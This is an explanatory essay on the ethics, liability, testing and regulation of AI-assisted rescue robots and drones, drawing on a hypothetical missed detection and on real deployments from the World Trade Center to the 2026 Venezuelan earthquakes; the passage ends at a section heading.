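The detector made the first error, but it can't explain itself to the man or pay for his care.

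The operator accepted a result without seeing the image that mattered. Checking all 212 images for 20 seconds each would have taken her about 71 minutes. If her instructions were only to check alerts, she followed them. If they also told her to open the five highest-scoring images when there was no alert, she shares responsibility for the miss, because image 118 would have been the first one she opened.

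The commander's first decision, to move the crew to C2, was reasonable because the chance of finding someone there was much higher. Her second, to send them to D1 at 15:40, depended on the 11% figure, which was wrong. Suppose the manual's probability of detection of 0.50 came from tests in clear air, and in dust the detector finds only one person in ten. The chance that someone was still in B7 was then 18%. This would not have changed the first decision, but the crew should have gone to B7 instead of D1, which the commander couldn't have known from her screen.

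So most of the responsibility lies with whoever put 0.50 into the planner. That should be the supplier if the manual didn't say the figure applied only to clear air, or the service if it used the figure despite being told. The service also set the alarm threshold at 0.60. A threshold of 0.40 would have flagged the man, but probably many rocks too, so choosing 0.60 was a fault only if nobody measured what it would miss.

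People will still be tempted to blame the operator, whose name appears in the log next to "accepts the result". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The log protects the operator because it also shows what happened before she clicked. It also provides the tracing that meaningful human control requires.

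### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to hold responsible. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. The developers of a learning system don't write the rules it learns, and its operator can't predict what it will do. If it causes harm, blaming the developers or the operator seems unfair.

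B7 has no such gap. The developers couldn't have predicted a score of 0.41 for image 118, but they could have tested the detector in dust and published the result. People can be responsible for an error rate without foreseeing each error. Responsibility in B7 is hard to assign because several people each contributed a little, which also happens in hospitals and factories that don't use AI.

Matthias's critics face a harder case if the supplier tested thoroughly, everyone followed good procedures, and the detector missed the man because of an unusual pattern on his blanket. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish blame from other kinds of responsibility, such as explaining a decision to those it affects and working to prevent harm. Even if nobody is to blame, the service should still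 explain to the man what happened, and the supplier should still correct the detector.

John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they spare people the burden of tragic choices. Commanders who decide who must wait for rescue do carry that burden, sometimes for years. But planning software can't explain the decision to the family of someone who waited, and a rule chosen publicly in advance would also keep the commander from carrying the burden alone.

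### Rescuers who act in good faith

Many legal systems protect people who try to help in an emergency from liability, mainly because they have to act within minutes, while a court can spend months reviewing what they did. Fear of being sued could also deter volunteers. The drawback is that a careless helper may not have to compensate someone they injure.

Legal protection for volunteers often has exceptions that matter for robots. The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields volunteers for non-profit and government bodies from liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence or for harm caused by operating a vehicle or aircraft for which the state requires a licence or insurance. A volunteer drone pilot should therefore ask a lawyer or insurer whether she is covered. The Act doesn't protect the organisation she volunteers for.

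In Germany, someone who acts to avert an imminent danger to another person is normally liable only for intent or gross negligence. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice declined to extend this rule to a fire service whose extinguishing foam had contaminated the ground, so a public service can also be liable for ordinary negligence.

This division is sensible. The operator and commander in B7 had only minutes to decide, so they deserve protection for honest mistakes. The people who wrote the manual and configured the planner had months, so they have less claim to that protection.

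### When the product is defective

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive, which did not settle whether software alone counted as a product. A rescue service buying a robot around this date should record when the manufacturer placed it on the market and check the national law.

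The man in B7 would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused his injury. The missed detection is a weak basis for his claim, because the detector would have missed him half the time even in clear air. The manual is a better basis, because instructions count under the directive when a product's safety is assessed, and the crew would have gone to him at 15:40 if the manual had given a correct figure for dust. He would still need medical evidence that an earlier rescue would have saved his leg.

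Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If the man sues only the manufacturer, whether he can also get the fire service's log depends on national procedural law.

In the case of the patterned blanket, the manufacturer might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is narrow because it fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, and a trial with that blanket would have revealed it. The directive also lets member states restrict the defence under certain conditions, so the man's chance of compensation may depend on the country where he was injured.

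## Testing and approving the robot before use

A trial in dust would have revealed the detector's weakness before anyone relied on it to search B7. That would have required someone to think of the trial and someone with the power to keep the robot out of service when it failed.

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first to eliminate poor designs before a crew gives up a weekend for an exercise.

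| Test | What it can show about an ethical requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How long each district waits, over thousands of invented disasters | Whether the drone sees anyone in real smoke |
| Standard test lane | Whether the camera and controls are good enough for the task | Whether the robot treats people fairly or frightens them |
| Exercise with a rescue team | Whether a tired commander catches a bad proposal | How injured people react, and how often rare failures happen |
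| Limited use in real incidents | Whether real conditions match the tested ones | People whom the robot missed and nobody ever found |

### Simulation

Some requirements are practical to test only in simulation. To check that a drone reaches residents over 70 almost as often as everyone else, a team needs to run thousands of simulated missions over the city's population map, varying which buildings have collapsed and which batteries are flat.

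Simulation results may not carry over to a real site. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, points out that roboticists often can't say why some simulated results hold in the real world. In her example, a robot has to get past obstacles its designers didn't model. If the obstacles are round, it is almost impossible to predict what the robot will do. She also imagines two teams of robots searching a building after a gas leak, one slow with long-range communication and the other fast with short-range communication. Nobody can tell beforehand which team would do better.

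Simulation is more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one. If a planner neglects the outskirts even when every simulated drone works perfectly, it is unlikely to do better in a real disaster.

### Standard test lanes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed repeatable tests for response robots, and the standards organisation ASTM International publishes many of them. In some tests, ground robots drive over ramps, gaps, hurdles and stairs built to fixed dimensions. Other tests measure radio range, image quality and how well an operator can search a maze using the robot's camera. Because anyone can build the same test courses, a buyer can compare two suppliers' robots without relying on the suppliers' claims.

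One NIST test for small drones measures how much detail the pilot can see. Buckets stand at set positions and angles, and each contains rings of decreasing size with a gap on one side. The pilot has to line the drone up with a bucket and read the direction of each gap from the image. Smaller rings earn more points, so the score reflects both the camera and the pilot's control of the aircraft.

The number of repetitions in a test matters as much as the lane the robot is tested on. Suppose a fire service requires a robot to cross a hurdle ten times in a row without failing. A robot that succeeds on only 80% of attempts would still pass about one time in nine. If the service required 30 crossings in a row, the same robot would pass about one time in 800.

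The lanes test few ethical requirements directly. A drone can read every ring and still miss a man in a brown cardigan, because his clothes lack the rings' sharp contrast. Mobility and image tests also don't show whether the robot startles a trapped person, whether its planner sends it to the outskirts, or who can open its footage. A service has to add its own tests for these, but it can use the same lanes, for instance by placing clothed dummies of different sizes beside the buckets and blowing dust across them.

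Competitions use similar courses. *16 Years* (2016), an account of the RoboCup Rescue league, describes a contest in which teams score points in a search task, compare their robots and get feedback from experts and users. But a high rank may come from one lucky run, so a rescue service should ask for the results of repeated trials instead.

### Exercises with rescue teams

In November 2017 the TRADR project spent four days at a training site with pipes, containers and tanks in the port of Rotterdam. TRADR (2017) reports that members of the harbour's fire service used its robots in a disaster response mission that included mapping the site for ground robots, patrolling with several robots, and searching for victims, fire and smoke.

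An exercise like this combines problems that the earlier tests keep separate, such as radio traffic, a tired operator and a spare battery left in the van. *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics* warns that research robots may not be as robust, fast and easy to use as rescue work requires. Drawing on experience that includes the World Trade Center, *Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations* puts the likelihood of failure in ground robots at roughly 50% for the driving system and 54% for the control system, though it doesn't say over what period. Trainers should therefore break something on purpose and time how long the crew takes to repair it or carry on without the robot.

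The people who built the robot shouldn't be the only ones to judge the exercise. Schiaffonati notes that in robotics the designer and the experimenter are often the same person, partly because the machines are so complex. That is reasonable while a team is still improving its robot, but for approval, someone else should hide the dummies and set the pass mark in advance.

*Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations* says that testing robots with vulnerable groups such as children and older people raises human rights problems. This is too cautious for older people, since most can decide for themselves whether to take part, and leaving them out would hide failures that affect them. Children are difficult to include, so a team can start with small dummies and recorded voices.

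Testers learn little about rare failures even from a long exercise, since 100 runs without an injury can't rule out, at 95% confidence, an injury rate of almost 3%. To find these failures, testers have to look for the conditions that produce them.

### Choosing difficult scenarios with SEED-SET

A simulated fire can have dozens of settings, such as the density of the trees and the position of a petrol station. Nobody can run every combination, and random ones mostly produce uninteresting cases. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses both measurements and people's preferences to choose which scenarios to run next.

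It relies on two Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict a value from a small number of examples and estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

1. The testers describe each scenario as a list of numbers and decide which outcomes to measure.
2. They run some scenarios. The first model learns to predict the outcomes from the scenario's settings.
3. A stakeholder sees the outcomes of two scenarios and picks one. From a series of such choices, the second model learns a score for any set of outcomes. Nobody has to state the score as a number.
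4. The program looks for the next pair of scenarios with the highest total value, runs them, asks for another choice and updates both models. It repeats this until the testing budget is used up.

The value of a candidate scenario *x* is

*V*(*x*) = information about outcomes + expected information about preferences + expected preference score

The first two terms favour scenarios from which the models would learn a lot. The third favours scenarios that the stakeholder would probably pick. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

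| Candidate | Information about outcomes | Information about preferences | Preference score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fire, similar to earlier runs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Fire between a petrol station and dense trees | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Unfamiliar layout with little to burn | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The program would run the second one. It is fairly new and probably severe, whereas the others have only one of these qualities.

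In the fire-rescue case, a simulated drone circles an area with houses, trees, food courts and sometimes a petrol station or museum. For each building, the software decides whether to spray fire retardant or keep exploring. Each scenario has 30 parameters, 9 of which affect the outcomes according to the main text, though an appendix lists 13. The three outcomes are damage from the retardant's chemicals, damage from fires the drone left untreated, and a spread factor that rises when buildings are close together.

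Here the "preferred" scenario was the more harmful one. The instructions asked for high chemical damage and a high spread factor because the tests were meant to find hard cases for the drone. Parashar and colleagues claim that, across their applications, SEED-SET produced up to twice as many optimal test cases as the comparison methods and covered the space of possible scenarios 1.25 times as well. When they removed parts of the formula in the fire case, they found that the preference score mattered most and the information terms added a smaller improvement.

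In the fire case, the language model GPT-4o made the choices instead of real stakeholders, following a rule that the researchers had written into its instructions. The researchers then graded the scenarios with nearly the same rule, a formula that added chemical damage to the spread factor. A high grade therefore shows that the search found what they had asked for, but not whether firefighters or residents would have asked for the same thing. Results stayed similar with other models and reworded instructions, but this consistency doesn't show that the models chose as stakeholders would.

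Parashar and colleagues compared the model with human data only once, using a survey of travel between Sydney and Melbourne. The model had to choose profiles of people likely to fly. The chosen profiles had an average travel time close to that of real air travellers (115 compared with 125), but their average waiting time was nearly twice as long (87 compared with 47). The researchers attribute the difference to their simulator, which produced long waits too often.

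The method also needs a complete list of outcomes from the start. The fire-rescue list contains no people, so a scenario in which the drone leaves a family behind would score no worse than one in which the house is empty. The drone also flew the same circular path in every test, and that path never brings the museum into view. A rescue service could draw up a better list from its value workshops and an EHAZOP session. It would still have to decide whose preferences to learn, because the researchers take the ethical criterion as given and do not claim that it is correct.

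SEED-SET is most useful for finding failures, and a rescue service shouldn't calculate a failure rate from its results, because the program deliberately selects severe cases. A robot that fails half of them may fail far less often in ordinary searches. To estimate how often it fails in ordinary searches, testers need a separate set of scenarios drawn at random from realistic conditions.

### Introducing the robot gradually

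In *Ethics for robots as experimental technologies*, Amigoni and Schiaffonati (2018) treat autonomous rescue robots as an experimental technology, one that people haven't used enough to estimate its risks and benefits precisely. To address Collingridge's dilemma, they propose introducing such robots gradually, in increasingly realistic settings.

CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* counts 49 disasters in 17 countries where people had used robots since the World Trade Center attack. That is little experience, given that about 432 disasters occurred in 2021 alone, and it is spread over many kinds of machine. Camera drones now have a much longer record. Calling a particular function experimental is more useful than calling the whole robot experimental. When a familiar drone gets a new detector, only its ability to detect people becomes experimental again.

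Amigoni and Schiaffonati apply a framework by van de Poel, and Schiaffonati later discusses how its sixteen conditions apply to rescue robots. Designers should first learn what they can in the laboratory. People should monitor the robot throughout and be able to change or stop the experiment, and someone has to be responsible for each stage. The service should avoid committing to one kind of machine too early, since replacing a fleet of wheeled robots is expensive if flying ones turn out to work better. Schiaffonati suggests scaling up from small buildings without victims to larger areas with people in them.

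A service could turn this into four steps, each with its own permission:

1. The robot searches empty buildings and training sites.
2. It searches real sites after a crew has finished, and the crew checks anything it finds.
3. It searches alongside crews, who may act on its sightings but don't skip a place because it found nobody.
4. Its results can also lower a place's priority.

The last step is the most dangerous, because from then on a missed person may wait longer than they would have without the robot.

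The service should set a stopping rule before each step. Suppose the supplier claims a 70% probability of detection. The service could return the robot to the previous step if it misses ten or more of the next 20 people or dummies. A robot that finds 70% would trigger this rule by bad luck about 5% of the time, while one that finds 40% would trigger it 87% of the time. A service might take years to accumulate 20 cases involving real people, so services would have to pool their results or keep hiding dummies. With real people, a service also learns about a miss only if somebody finds the person later.

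Stopping the robot is a separate problem from ending the experiment. Schiaffonati suggests a large red button for moments when a robot endangers a victim. But a victim whose arms are pinned can't press a button on the robot, and a button at the control station won't work if the radio link fails. Stopping the robot can also do harm if it is carrying a casualty or is the only voice a trapped person can hear. The test should therefore check what happens after someone presses the button.

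Sending a robot into rubble is an experiment if nobody knows how it will perform there, though critics may object that rescue is no place for experiments. Calling it an experiment at least reminds people to record the result. A stronger objection is that each cautious step delays a machine that might save someone. That is a reason to keep the steps short when the evidence is good and to allow exceptions in an emergency.

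### Sending a prototype into a disaster

The snake robots in Venezuela were research prototypes. Supporters of deploying prototypes argue that an unproven robot cannot make things worse for a trapped person who would otherwise die.

This holds if the robot enters a gap that no rescuer, dog or tested machine can reach, and if running it takes nothing away from anyone else. Running it usually does take something away. Suppose a crew of twelve can free six people in a day. If three of them spend the day carrying and operating a prototype, and the other nine free only five people, the prototype must lead to one extra rescue that day to break even. The people who lose out are in other buildings and had no chance to compare the options.

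Medicine has faced the same question. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, a panel of the World Health Organization concluded that doctors could ethically offer unproven treatments under certain conditions, including consent where possible and a duty to collect and share the results. A rescue service could adopt similar conditions for a prototype:

- No tested method can do the job in time.
- Trials have shown that the robot probably works in comparable conditions and doesn't make things worse.
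- The incident commander can refuse it without pressure from the supplier, and can end its use at any time.
- The robot may look and report, but it may not move rubble or people.
- An observer records every use, and the team publishes the failures too.

A rescue commander needs a robot's trial results before a disaster, because she can't run tests during one. A supplier who turns up with a new robot may want the publicity. If nobody knows whether the robot has worked in dust, she should keep her crew digging instead of using it, unless there is no other way to search a gap in the rubble.

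Testing can also be unfair between countries if a company tries its prototypes after earthquakes in poor countries and sells the finished robot to rich ones. Van de Poel's conditions require hazards and benefits to be distributed fairly, so the company could leave a working robot where it ran the tests and train local crews to use it.

### What consent can mean under rubble

Informed consent requires a person to understand the risks and be free to refuse. An unconscious victim can't give it, and a trapped victim who is conscious can say yes to a robot but has no real alternative and no time to ask about error rates. Schiaffonati concludes that informed consent can't work in these emergencies and looks for substitutes.

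One option is approval by a democratically legitimate body, such as a city council, which could decide before an earthquake which experimental functions the fire service may use. Approval by a majority could still impose sacrifices on a few people, so Schiaffonati also suggests involving former victims in planning the experiments. Lights and sounds can at least alert a victim to the robot's presence. A conscious victim should be able to refuse to let a robot carry her.

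US rules on emergency medical research offer a more detailed model. Since 1996 they have allowed some trials with patients who can't consent, if their lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and taking part may benefit them. Researchers must consult the community and inform the public before they start. For a robot trial, the fire service could hold meetings in different districts, publish the plan and tell survivors afterwards that an experimental robot took part in their rescue.

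Whether trapped people would accept a robot's help probably depends on what it does. Almost anyone under rubble would want a camera to look for them, so a rescue service can reasonably presume they agree to that. It can't presume the same for an untested arm that would pull at their leg. The service should ask before using the arm if the person can answer. If they can't, it should use the arm only if they would very probably die before a crew arrived.

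Rescuers also have to be asked for their consent, because they work beside the robot. A firefighter under orders may not feel free to object, so volunteers should come forward before the deployment. The ethics of such trials is still a young field. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025) is a doctoral dissertation on the foundations of research ethics for technology tested in the real world.

### What the AI Act requires

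European law has no single approval for rescue robots. The rules depend on what the software does and what kind of machine it runs on.

The AI Act (Annex III, point 5(d)) lists AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch first responders, set priorities among dispatches, or triage emergency patients. A planner that ranks buildings for rescue crews probably falls under this point. It is less clear whether a detector that only marks shapes in images does. The Act exempts some systems that perform a preparatory task and don't materially influence a decision. A supplier might claim this exemption for the detector, but the claim would be weak if crews moved elsewhere whenever it found nobody.

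Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check their data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Oversight includes making people aware that they may rely too much on the output. For dispatch and triage systems, the supplier checks compliance itself, with no outside assessor. A public fire service has to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

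These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. A service that buys a dispatch planner before the duties apply can still write them into the contract.

Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a market surveillance authority permit a high-risk system for a limited time before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives and health. If there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, a civil protection authority may start using the system first and request permission during or after use, without undue delay. If the market surveillance authority refuses, the users must stop immediately and discard all the results. Taken literally, those results could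 include a map showing where people might be trapped, which is a strong reason to seek permission before a disaster.

The exception postpones the assessment procedure, but the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. A supplier with no test results would struggle to show that. For AI in machinery and certain other products, the 2024 text refers instead to the exceptions in the product's own legislation.

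The Act has a separate route for testing Annex III systems in real conditions before sale. It requires a plan approved by the authority and informed consent from the test subjects. The Act makes an exception to consent for law enforcement but not for fire services. If a trapped person counts as a subject, a fire service could hardly use this route for a live search, though it could use it for exercises with volunteers.

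### Machinery rules and the robots they leave out

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most ground robots that a fire service would buy, with or without AI. Manufacturers must address hazards such as crushing and loss of control, as well as psychological stress from interacting with the machine. The duty to address stress gives them a legal reason to test whether a robot frightens people.

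The regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" if they ensure a safety function, such as stopping a robot before it hits someone. Whether this category includes a model that stops learning before sale is debatable, so a manufacturer should ask the assessor early. It should also ask about lost radio links, because the regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and stop them remotely. A robot deep in rubble probably could not provide this without a link.

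| System | AI Act's high-risk duties | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that ranks places for crews | Probably, as a dispatch system | Normally no, if sold as separate software |
| Tracked robot steered by hand, without AI | No | Yes |
| Ground robot that avoids people by machine learning | Possibly, as part of a regulated product | Yes, perhaps with outside assessment |
| Camera drone | Mostly left to aviation law, unless its software also sets dispatch priorities | Not where aviation law covers the same safety requirements |
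| Uncrewed rescue boat | Only if its software has a listed high-risk use | Generally no, as a means of transport on water |
| Robot built specially for the police | Depends on its use | No |
| Robot used only for military purposes | No | No, if specially built for them |

Negotiators of the 2026 amendments disagreed about the overlap between the AI Act and machinery law, so manufacturers of ground robots need to check the amended text rather than the 2024 version. The Machinery Regulation exempts research robots specially made for temporary use in laboratories, but a team that takes one to an earthquake can't count on that exemption.

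A robot can fall outside these laws and still be unsafe. A boat that fails to detect swimmers or a hand-steered robot that terrifies a child may contain no high-risk AI.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires approval of rescue software or ground robots before sale. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates drone flights and can authorise some emergency operations quickly, but it assesses the safety of the flight, not how fairly the drone searches. A 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but this doesn't cover a county fire service, whose main protection is the purchase contract. In that contract, the fire service can require NIST test results, a trial in dust and smoke with its own crews, and the right to return a robot that fails.

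## What happened in real disasters

Responders have used robots in disasters for 25 years, so we can check the requirements against what happened. The record has gaps, and much of it comes from people who built or sold the robots or brought them to the disasters.

### Ground robots from New York to Mexico City

After the attack on the World Trade Center in September 2001, teams organised by CRASAR put small tracked robots into gaps in the rubble. Operators steered them by cable or radio while watching video from their cameras. The robots found human remains but no survivors. The crew lost contact with at least one wireless robot inside the pile and never recovered it.

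In 2003, Jennifer Casper and Robin Murphy analysed the deployment and reported 17 findings, many of them about the people involved. Each robot took two people to run. Grey dust covered everything, which made objects on the screen hard to recognise, and the crews had hardly slept. The analysis supports putting a second person at the screen and testing detectors in dust. It also casts doubt on any plan to use robots to reduce the number of staff.

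On 17 April 2011, staff of TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, steered two American PackBot robots into the damaged reactor buildings so that workers didn't have to go in. In Unit 3 the robots measured radiation of up to 57 millisieverts an hour. The emergency limit for a worker was 250 millisieverts in total, which someone standing at that spot would have reached in less than four and a half hours.

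A Japanese rescue robot called Quince later climbed to the upper floors. Thick walls block radio, so Quince trailed a communication cable. In October 2011 the cable failed in Unit 2, and TEPCO had to leave the robot on the third floor. Robots sent deeper into the reactors in 2015 and 2017 also got stuck.

Fukushima is good evidence that robots can protect responders, but they reduce the total radiation dose by less than it first appears, because the people who handle them are exposed too. Two inspectors who needed ten minutes at the worst spot would have received 9.5 millisieverts each, or 19 together. If four people each receive 3 millisieverts while preparing and cleaning the robot, the total is 12, a reduction of only 7. A requirement to limit workers' radiation exposure should therefore cover the whole job, including any attempt to retrieve a stuck robot.

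In August 2016 an earthquake badly damaged two historic churches in Amatrice, in central Italy. The Italian fire service asked the TRADR team for help, and on 1 September the team used remotely steered ground robots and drones to build three-dimensional models of both. Engineers could use the models to plan how to prop up the walls without standing under them. The area remained dangerous, and a stronger earthquake hit the region on 30 October. The mission supported personal safety, a value firefighters had named in TRADR's workshops. But surveying a church is less urgent than searching for people and leaves more time to plan a route, so buyers can learn little from this mission about how the same robots would perform in a search.

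Carnegie Mellon's snake robot searched for people in Mexico City after the September 2017 earthquake. Its operator, Matt Travers, describes the deployment in IEEE Spectrum's *What CMU's Snake Robot Team Learned While Searching for Mexican Earthquake Survivors*. His team spent three days with one Red Cross crew, which used its microphones twice and the robot once. Dogs and microphones were the main tools because smell and sound travel through concrete much better than light does. *Snake Robot Urban Search After the 2017 Mexico City Earthquake* (Whitman, Zevallos and colleagues, 2018) reports that the robot looked into two voids that ordinary search cameras couldn't reach, and that the team confirmed an open area was unoccupied.

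The crew needed little persuading that the robot could be useful. Travers had much more trouble getting to a building, because so many people were trying to help. His remark about light and sound also supports giving such a robot a microphone, since its camera relies on sight, the sense that works worst in rubble.

### Snake robots in La Guaira

On the evening of 24 June 2026, two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela 39 seconds apart. About two weeks later, the foreign minister reported 190 collapsed buildings and 6,462 people rescued, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Ministerial-level Member States Virtual Briefing on the humanitarian response to the earthquakes*.

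The snake robots came because a private citizen looked for help. *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims* (Stepler, 2026) reports that Beatriz Gonzalez, a Venezuelan living in Atlanta, asked the chatbot Grok who could help, found an article about the Mexico City deployment through it, and e-mailed Howie Choset, who heads the laboratory. His team was in Miami with its robots within 24 hours, but then had to find a flight. Clubic reports that three robots reached Venezuela on 30 June in a private jet found by Gonzalez's contacts. They arrived more than two days after the end of the first 72 hours, when rescuers usually have the best chance of finding people alive. The longer limit of 96 hours had also passed. An agreement with a rescue organisation before the earthquake might have saved more time than any improvement to the robot.

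The team worked in La Guaira, on the coast near Caracas, until 3 July. One member, Darwin Mick, drove the robot and repaired it during searches. A cable from a battery in the control case powered each robot, so a driver could keep control where a radio signal would have failed. The software only coordinated the body segments, and a person chose every destination.

In one building, dogs had found no survivors, but infrared cameras suggested that someone might be there. The robot went 4.5 to 6 metres into an opening that rescuers couldn't enter safely, and the team concluded that no one was there, alive or dead, according to Chaco Prensa's *Así son los robots serpiente que se usan para buscar sobrevivientes* (2026). If the crew would otherwise have spent a day cutting its way to that spot, it could use that day to search another building.

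That the robot found no survivors is weak evidence against it. Carnegie Mellon University gives no exact number of searches, but if there were ten, a robot that finds a survivor in one search out of five would still find nobody about 11% of the time. Many trapped people had also probably died by the time the robot arrived.

Power, transport, communication and repairs all caused trouble, so a buyer should test how quickly a crew can unpack, power and repair a robot, as well as how well it climbs. Descriptions of the Venezuelan robots again mention a camera but no microphone or speaker. Nine years earlier, rescuers in Mexico City had assumed that the robot would have both. Clubic mentions one improvement, lidar, a laser sensor that would help the driver by mapping the rubble in three dimensions but wouldn't let a trapped person answer rescuers.

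### The father and the robot

Clubic describes what appears to be the same search from a father's point of view. The father hoped the robot would find his child alive, but it found no trace of the child. Choset told Stepler that he had also sat outside a building with a woman who didn't know whether her husband was alive.

When a team arrives from another country with a robot nobody there has seen before, relatives of the missing may reasonably think it is the tool the search had lacked. The team can't prevent that hope, but it can avoid adding to it. Before the robot goes in, someone who speaks the relatives' language should explain how far it can reach and that it may find a body or nothing at all. Afterwards, the relatives need to know which opening the camera examined and whether anyone will search the rest of the building.

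Conflicting test results make this harder. Suppose there are 1,000 voids like the one in La Guaira, and 100 of them hold a person. Dogs miss 20% of the people and react at 5% of the empty voids. The infrared camera detects 60% of the people and gives a false signal at 20% of the empty voids. If the two tests are independent, the dogs will stay silent while the camera gives a signal at 12 occupied voids and 171 empty ones. The chance that one of these voids holds a person is 12 ÷ 183, or about 7%. If a robot that detects 70% of people then sees nobody, the chance falls to about 2%.

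The figures are invented, but they show how different the same evidence can sound. A crew that tells the father "infrared found something" leaves him imagining a living child, although the odds are more than ten to one that the void is empty. A seven per cent chance may still justify searching it.

Other families in La Guaira went through this for weeks. *Venezuela quake rescuers believe boy, 9, is alive under rubble*, a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald, follows the search for Fabio Bastardo. On day 9, Portuguese and Spanish teams found no signs of life with sonar and ground-penetrating radar. Two days later, a Venezuelan team believed someone was answering questions with knocks. A Mexican team then reported responses in a sound test, and volunteers with a small camera thought they saw blinking eyes. On day 16, after rain had collapsed the tunnels, a thermal test again suggested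 life, and the crews resumed digging. Rescuers had also believed for more than a week that another boy, Lucas Gámez, was alive, but then found his body.

None of those tests required a robot, but robots add to the same confusion by producing more readings. On 3 July a Spanish team used dogs and ran thermal tests with a drone because a family said it had heard a child, according to El Deber's *Rescatistas despliegan drones y perros para evaluar el rescate de un niño* (2026). A thermal camera measures surface temperature, so it can't detect a person through a concrete slab, and sun-warmed rubble can look like a warm body. Someone should explain these limits to the family before the drone takes off.

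Even a correct sensor reading can raise hopes that later prove false. The Peninsula (2026) describes a search that rescuers abandoned after 30 hours. Their sensors had detected life earlier but then showed nothing. The family may never know whether the person died after the first signal or the signal was wrong.

Crews would do better to tell relatives each result, along with what the test can miss, than to withhold results until they are certain. Withholding them would spare some people a second loss, but the Daily Herald also reports that families pulled out people whom others had assumed dead, which they could do only because they kept looking. Crews would also do better to let one person speak for all the teams at a building. According to the article, the international volunteers rarely spoke the same language, and each test seemed to bring a different answer.

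A photograph published by Carnegie Mellon shows civilians and rescue workers watching live images from the snake robot. A relative who watches may recognise a shoe or a bedroom that an operator would overlook, but may also see their child's body. The team should ask relatives whether they want to watch, have someone sit with them, and keep the screen away from the crowd.

### Small drones inside collapsed buildings

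Two days after the earthquakes, the UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, told the news agency AFP that rescuers were flying drones into buildings people couldn't enter, to look for survivors. The claim that the drones found people comes from an opinion piece in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, according to which Fletcher credited "cockroach drones" with finds in the rubble. These are quadcopters about 20 centimetres across that transmit thermal video. The piece doesn't say how many people they found or where, and its authors work for a company that advises on drones.

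The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli drone tech helping Mexican rescuers in Venezuela* reports that the manufacturer Xtend supplied two drone models to the brigade Topos Tlatelolco. One scouts from outside, and the other weighs 1.2 kilograms and can fly inside a building for about ten minutes. The drones handle navigation, and one operator commands both. The newspaper says that 72 hours after the earthquakes, they helped the brigade rescue a man trapped between a roof and a collapsed wall. It attributes this to unnamed "local reports", and much of the article is the company's own description of its products.

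Infobae separately confirms that the brigade flew a drone to map the area and choose ways in, but not that a drone found this man. Shipping records could help check that claim by showing whether Xtend's drones had arrived by around 27 June, when he was rescued. The crew could say whether a drone found him or only helped choose a route after neighbours had heard him.

McNabb (2026), in *Venezuela Earthquakes Show the Power of Drones*, reports a talk by Juan Plaza, who runs an aviation consultancy. Plaza had received many reports of thermal drones locating people at night, but he called the reports anecdotal. It seems likely that drones helped find some people in Venezuela, but there is no reliable count of how many.

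Drones may also have led crews away from people. In Meganoticias' *Hay una hilera de 8 o 10 edificios derrumbados*, the correspondent Fernando Tineo says teams used drones to inspect collapsed buildings four days after the earthquakes. If they found nobody alive, he explains, they marked the building to show that nobody inside was alive and moved on.

No drone could have established that. Fletcher told the UN briefing about a 14-storey building that had collapsed to a height of a few feet, with its floors inches apart. A 20-centimetre drone can't fly between them. Suppose it can inspect 15% of the places where a person might lie and detects 90% of the people there. It then has a 13.5% chance of detecting someone who is in the building. If the chance that someone was inside was 20% before the flight, finding no one lowers it only to about 18%.

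On 2 July, four days after Tineo's report, rescuers pulled a 43-year-old security guard alive from a collapsed basement (Pesce and Arraez, 2026, *Venezuelan security guard pulled alive from earthquake basement rubble after 8 days*). Nothing indicates that anyone had marked his building as empty, but his survival shows that such a mark could leave a living person trapped inside.

Tineo also said there were too few people to work on every building at once, so the teams had good reason to move on. A crew should go to a building with a 40% chance of holding someone before one with an 18% chance. The mistake is in what the mark means. International search teams already have a marking system that records who searched a building, when and how thoroughly. A drone crew can write "drone only, upper voids, 28 June", so the next team knows what is left to search.

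### Military drones over a disaster

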